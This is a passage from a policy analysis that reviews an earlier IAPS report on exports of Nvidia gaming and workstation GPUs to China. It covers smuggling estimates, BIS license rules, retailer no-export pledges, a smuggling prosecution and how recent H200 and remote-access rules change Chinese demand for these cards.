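That may be changing. In *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, Liu reported in December 2026, citing three people with direct knowledge of the work, that ByteDance and other companies had found they could train models by connecting large numbers of desktop chips. 정 reports more narrowly that early tests showed linked RTX Pro 5500s could pre-train small models. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and it usually uses most of the compute.

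The tests support the IAPS view that engineers could get these cards to work together. They do not show that a frontier run is practical, because small models need far fewer chips and Nvidia had yet to ship the card in volume. The RTX Pro 5500 connects through a PCI Express 5.0 slot, according to the preliminary specifications in 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026). That is about twice as fast as the RTX 4090's slot but about a seventh as fast as the H100's links. 정 also notes that linking many of the cards raises electricity use and running costs. Still, buyers who acquired cards for inference could later use some of them for training, and a government that approved the sales assuming the cards were for inference could not easily tell.

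### Whether demand depended on the alternatives

IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend on Chinese AI chips, smuggling and rented compute. This was largely right, although Chinese companies still ran short of compute even as these alternatives grew.

China roughly doubled its production of AI chips in 2026, according to the Financial Times report on the million cards, but its largest technology companies needed more. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that the company was limiting sales abroad because it was struggling to meet demand at home. Many Chinese companies want domestic chips. Fortune (2026) described a survey of 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail who expected Nvidia's market share to shrink. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also plan to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. The shortage of domestic chips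 seems to explain the Nvidia orders better than a preference for Nvidia does.

IAPS also forecast that a stockpile would provide at most a fifth as much compute as Chinese-made chips. A rough calculation suggests this may have been too low for 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a million RTX 5090s would match the peak speed of about 270,000 of them. For the cards to provide no more than a fifth as much compute as Chinese-made chips, China would have had to make at least 1.3 million chips of that class that year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and even twice that number is far below 1.3 million. But some industry analysts put Huawei's output several times higher, other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and many of the million cards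 were slower than an RTX 5090. The forecast also covered a decade, and Chinese output could grow much faster than purchases of gaming cards.

Smuggling supplied compute on a similar scale. In the 2025 CNAS report on smuggling, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At three gaming cards per data center GPU, 140,000 data center GPUs would train as fast as 420,000 gaming cards. Smuggling continued in 2025, and a Financial Times investigation found at least $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in three months of that year, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. At about $69,000 per GPU, the black-market price of a B300 before it doubled, that would be around 15,000 chips.

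Researchers have been able to document far fewer individual purchases. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions bought in that period. This count is a minimum from one kind of record, so it does not contradict the much larger estimates, but it shows how much they depend on inference and anonymous sources.

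Renting was probably the most important alternative for training large models. According to Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025), Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, and such training had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20. This fits how the companies planned to use workstation cards, with the demanding training runs abroad and much of the inference at home.

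Access to rented GPUs became less secure in November 2026. Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its GPUs overseas (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Days later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies hurrying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules on remote use. Washington did so on 16 November. The reports of ByteDance's training tests on desktop chips followed about two weeks later.

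## What the report recommended and what was done

IAPS wanted to leave most of the trade in gaming cards alone and restrict only the cards and buyers that could matter for large AI models. Its eleven recommendations were for BIS, other policymakers such as members of Congress, and GPU makers.

| For | Recommendation | Reason IAPS gave |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Keep the distinction between data center chips and others for now, and look for a technical definition to replace it | Chip makers can design around precise limits, and nobody had proposed a good enough definition |
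| BIS | Monitor how many gaming cards go to China and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads | The problem is complex and changes quickly |
| BIS | Deny License Exceptions to listed companies and those close to them through ownership or partnership | They pose a higher security risk |
| BIS | Deny License Exceptions for future gaming cards that are highly suitable for large AI workloads | Later generations may be better at this work |
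| BIS | Require due diligence from exporters that want a License Exception | A few US companies dominate the market and can spot smuggling |
| Congress and others | Make clear that BIS can and must restrict high-end gaming cards if they threaten national security | BIS needs support in its mission |
| Congress | Give BIS the $223 million it requested for 2025, up from $191 million | BIS is short of staff and has outdated tools |
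| GPU makers | Void the warranty of gaming cards used in data centers in countries of concern | This would discourage the practice |
| GPU makers | Publicly refuse support, including software updates, to such users | This would also discourage it |
| GPU makers | Avoid selling to distributors if the cards could well end up in a data center | The industry knows its own market |
| GPU makers | Make gaming cards more distinct from data center GPUs | BIS could then target its controls better |

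Gupta and colleagues doubted that any policy of this kind could work. They argued that China's main AI companies were still getting restricted chips, and that its laboratories had used better training methods to build leading models on weaker, legal chips. But the controls do seem to be causing a shortage, because companies that could get all the computing power they needed would not order 3 million workstation cards. IAPS's aim was also more modest than stopping Chinese AI, as a smaller stockpile would delay a large training run but not prevent it.

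The US government and Nvidia later took several steps that resemble the recommendations. They had their own reasons, so this is not evidence that they acted on the report. For example, the budget figure was BIS's own request.

### The label and the exception survive

BIS kept the distinction between data center chips and other chips. In August 2026 exporters could still use the NAC exception, and BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* still asked them for a document showing whether the maker had designed or marketed the product for data centers or for consumers.

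The RTX 5090 has the same legal status as the RTX 4090. Its dense 4-bit speed gives a TPP of about 6,700, roughly 40% over the threshold. To send it to China, an exporter therefore needs either a license or BIS's agreement to use the exception.

The exception is poorly suited to selling cards to gamers. BIS returns any notice that names more than one final recipient or more than one end user, and earlier BIS guidance also barred distributors from taking part. Gaming cards normally reach players through distributors and shops, and an exporter cannot name thousands of customers in advance. A single company buying cards for its own servers meets the conditions much more easily, although it is the kind of buyer that worried IAPS. However, the exporter must name that buyer in the notice, so BIS can refuse.

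US law keeps applications to use the exception confidential, so the public does not know whether BIS has let anyone use it for the RTX 5090. Nvidia does not seem to rely on the exception, since it made the RTX 5090 D for China instead. The result for the RTX 5090 itself is close to what IAPS wanted for cards well suited to AI.

The larger problem is that three of the five recommendations to BIS would work by denying License Exceptions or attaching conditions to them, which does not affect cards that need no exception. The RTX 5090 D and the RTX Pro 5500 need none because they stay below the TPP threshold. Monitoring has the same weakness. The best public figure for China's purchases came from industry insiders who spoke to a newspaper. BIS may know more than it has published, but its notification system would not have counted most of the cards that Nvidia designed for China.

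BIS could lower the threshold or drop the exemption for non-data-center chips, but that would affect more ordinary products. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the 2023 criteria already covered some general-purpose processors, whether or not BIS intended this. Three Tachyum processors and a Tesla chip might need a full license for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to qualify for the NAC exception.

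Nvidia made a similar complaint in January 2025 that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, would control technology already common in gaming PCs. This was an exaggeration at the time. The RTX 5080, the next card down from the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 3,600, well under the threshold of 4,800. But that is about 15% more than the RTX 4080, and at the same rate this class of card would reach the threshold in two more generations, so the complaint will become more accurate if BIS leaves the threshold unchanged.

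The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. The requirement was still in the regulations in early 2026, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington.

The April 2025 limit on memory bandwidth was a step toward the technical definition IAPS hoped for. But Nvidia's next workstation cards for China came in just under the reported figure, which supports the IAPS warning about precise limits.

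### Listed companies and their subsidiaries

When IAPS wrote its report, a company on the Entity List could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule went further than IAPS had proposed, because listed companies usually need a license for everything covered by US export rules. A subsidiary would therefore have needed a license even for slower gaming cards shipped from the United States.

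The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it.

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS stated that exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the chips go to another country. This requirement dates from November 2023. An RTX 5090 sent to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia therefore needs the same clearance as one sent to Shanghai.

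Rules like these depend on knowing who owns the buyer. In a study of how restricted chips still reach China, C4ADS (2026) traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. If ownership is hard to establish for an importer of that size, it will be harder for a small trading company that buys a few hundred gaming cards.

### Money and bills in Congress

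Congress did not give BIS the increase for 2025. It passed a law that kept most agencies at their existing budgets, so BIS stayed at about $191 million. For 2026, the Trump administration asked for $303 million and Congress approved $235 million. That was 23% more than the year before and slightly above the figure IAPS had supported for 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still small for the task of enforcing chip export controls, though it shares the work with the FBI and other agencies. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over servers worth $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's annual budget.

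The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced chips have a way of verifying their location. The bill as introduced defines those chips by their export classification, so it would cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but not gaming cards below the TPP threshold. Location checks could help BIS find smuggled RTX 5090s, but they would not affect cards that Nvidia can legally ship to China.

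The bill does not give BIS the instruction that IAPS wanted. BIS already has broad power to control exports under a 2018 law, so such an instruction would mostly help politically, by making it easier for officials to restrict a popular consumer product over its maker's objections.

### Distributors and shops

In May 2025 BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which describes how smugglers divert chips and what sellers should watch for. The guidance is milder than the IAPS proposal, which would have made due diligence a condition of using a License Exception.

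The guidance may have affected how ordinary shops sell gaming GPUs. Around the end of September 2026, the US electronics chain Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers to sign a declaration. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) reported that buyers must show photo ID, state where they will install the card and promise to keep it in the United States. According to *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (TweakTown, 2026), the paperwork follows federal guidance against diversion, but the government does not appear to require the form. That guidance is probably the May 2025 document.

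The best account of Micro Center's form for RTX 5090 buyers comes from a customer who bought a complete PC with the card and posted about it on Reddit. According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, the buyer must be buying the PC for personal or business use in the US, or must name the real user, and may not export it or resell it in a way that takes it out of the country. Two customers said that Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before.

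TechSpot doubted that anyone could enforce the promise, since someone who buys the PC secondhand years later, or steals it, might take it abroad. These are fair objections, but the form could still help prosecutors. In a criminal export case, they have to show that the defendant broke the law willfully, and someone who has signed a no-export promise will find it hard to plead ignorance.

Buying cards one at a time is also a slow and expensive way to build a stockpile. By October 2026, RTX 5090s were selling for more than $7,000 in the US, while Chinese traders were charging about $7,500. A smuggler who paid the US price would have little left after travel and other costs. Complete PCs often cost less than the card alone, which gave resellers a reason to buy the PC and remove the card. This may be why the declaration covers PCs too.

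A serious stockpiler would buy from distributors rather than shops. Overclock3D's *MSI denies involvement in HUGE Chinese RTX 5090 imports* describes pictures of what seemed to be hundreds of RTX 5090s on pallets in a Chinese city. MSI, which builds and sells graphics cards with Nvidia's chips, said it had never shipped that model to China and that the cards could only have arrived through unauthorized distributors. If so, MSI either did not know what its customers' customers were doing or could not stop them. This supports the IAPS advice to concentrate on distributors, because refusing one distributor's order can stop more cards than making hundreds of shop customers fill in forms.

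Nvidia also reportedly shortened its list of authorized customers in Asia in 2026, which is the kind of scrutiny IAPS had asked for. But this scrutiny applies to the first sale, and the pallets of MSI cards suggest that GPUs are diverted later.

### A prosecution that names gaming cards

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork to send restricted servers to China through other countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports allegations that Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in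 ten months. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges and up to 10 years for smuggling.

Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* that the case names both gaming cards. The cards were probably a small part of the business. In one alleged order, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s cost less than $13,000 at the launch price, so these servers almost certainly held data center GPUs. The RTX 5090 also went on sale only in January 2025, after the alleged purchases. If the allegations are true, the case shows that a seller of smuggled servers was also interested in gaming cards, but it provides little evidence of how many reached China.

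### What Nvidia could do to the cards

Withdrawing warranties and support would have a limited effect on the buyers IAPS had in mind. A workshop that moves a GPU to a new board has already given up the manufacturer's warranty, and anyone can download Nvidia's gaming drivers. The largest Chinese companies have also turned to workstation cards. Nvidia's ban on data center use applies only to the GeForce and Titan lines, so a ByteDance or Alibaba server using RTX Pro 5500s would not violate it.

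Nvidia has made at least one gaming card more distinct from its AI products. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* reports that the company limited the AI speed of the RTX 5090 D V2 in firmware, the software built into the card, and reduced its memory so it would not work well as an AI accelerator at scale. The same analysis says Nvidia made the card only for China, which has since blocked it. Nvidia also offers Chinese customers the RTX Pro 5500, which is designed for server racks and blurs the line between gaming and AI products enough to more than offset the change to the gaming card.

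Limits of this kind can also fail. In 2021 Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on the RTX 3060 so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and in 2022 a mining software company found a way around it on most of the affected cards. A limit in the chip itself is harder to undo, but Nvidia's customers outside China would probably object to one, since many people buy the RTX 5090 for AI.

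### H200 sales and remote access

Two rules from 2026 changed how attractive gaming cards are without mentioning them. In January, BIS began to review license applications for the H200 and similar data center GPUs case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The conditions require an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer to screen its users to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the applicant to list remote users from China and several other countries. Covington explains that the sales also involve a 25% payment to the US government.

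A company that can buy H200s has much less reason to train models on gaming cards. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so in 16-bit training it matches about 4.7 RTX 5090s, and it has much faster links to other chips. But Beijing has let in few H200s. The 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent could import would equal about 94,000 RTX 5090s, less than a tenth of the million cards that Chinese companies had reportedly bought. Under the rule, selling an H200 also takes much more paperwork than selling an RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia can ship to the same customer without a laboratory test, a list of users or notice to BIS.

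The remote access rule of 16 November has the opposite effect. Chinese companies had been training their largest models on rented GPUs in Southeast Asia, and tighter rules on this make hardware inside China more valuable. A company that loses its rented GPUs can replace them at home with scarce Chinese chips, H200s if the US and Chinese governments both agree, or gaming and workstation cards. Of these, the cards below the TPP threshold are the only Nvidia products it can buy without US government approval.
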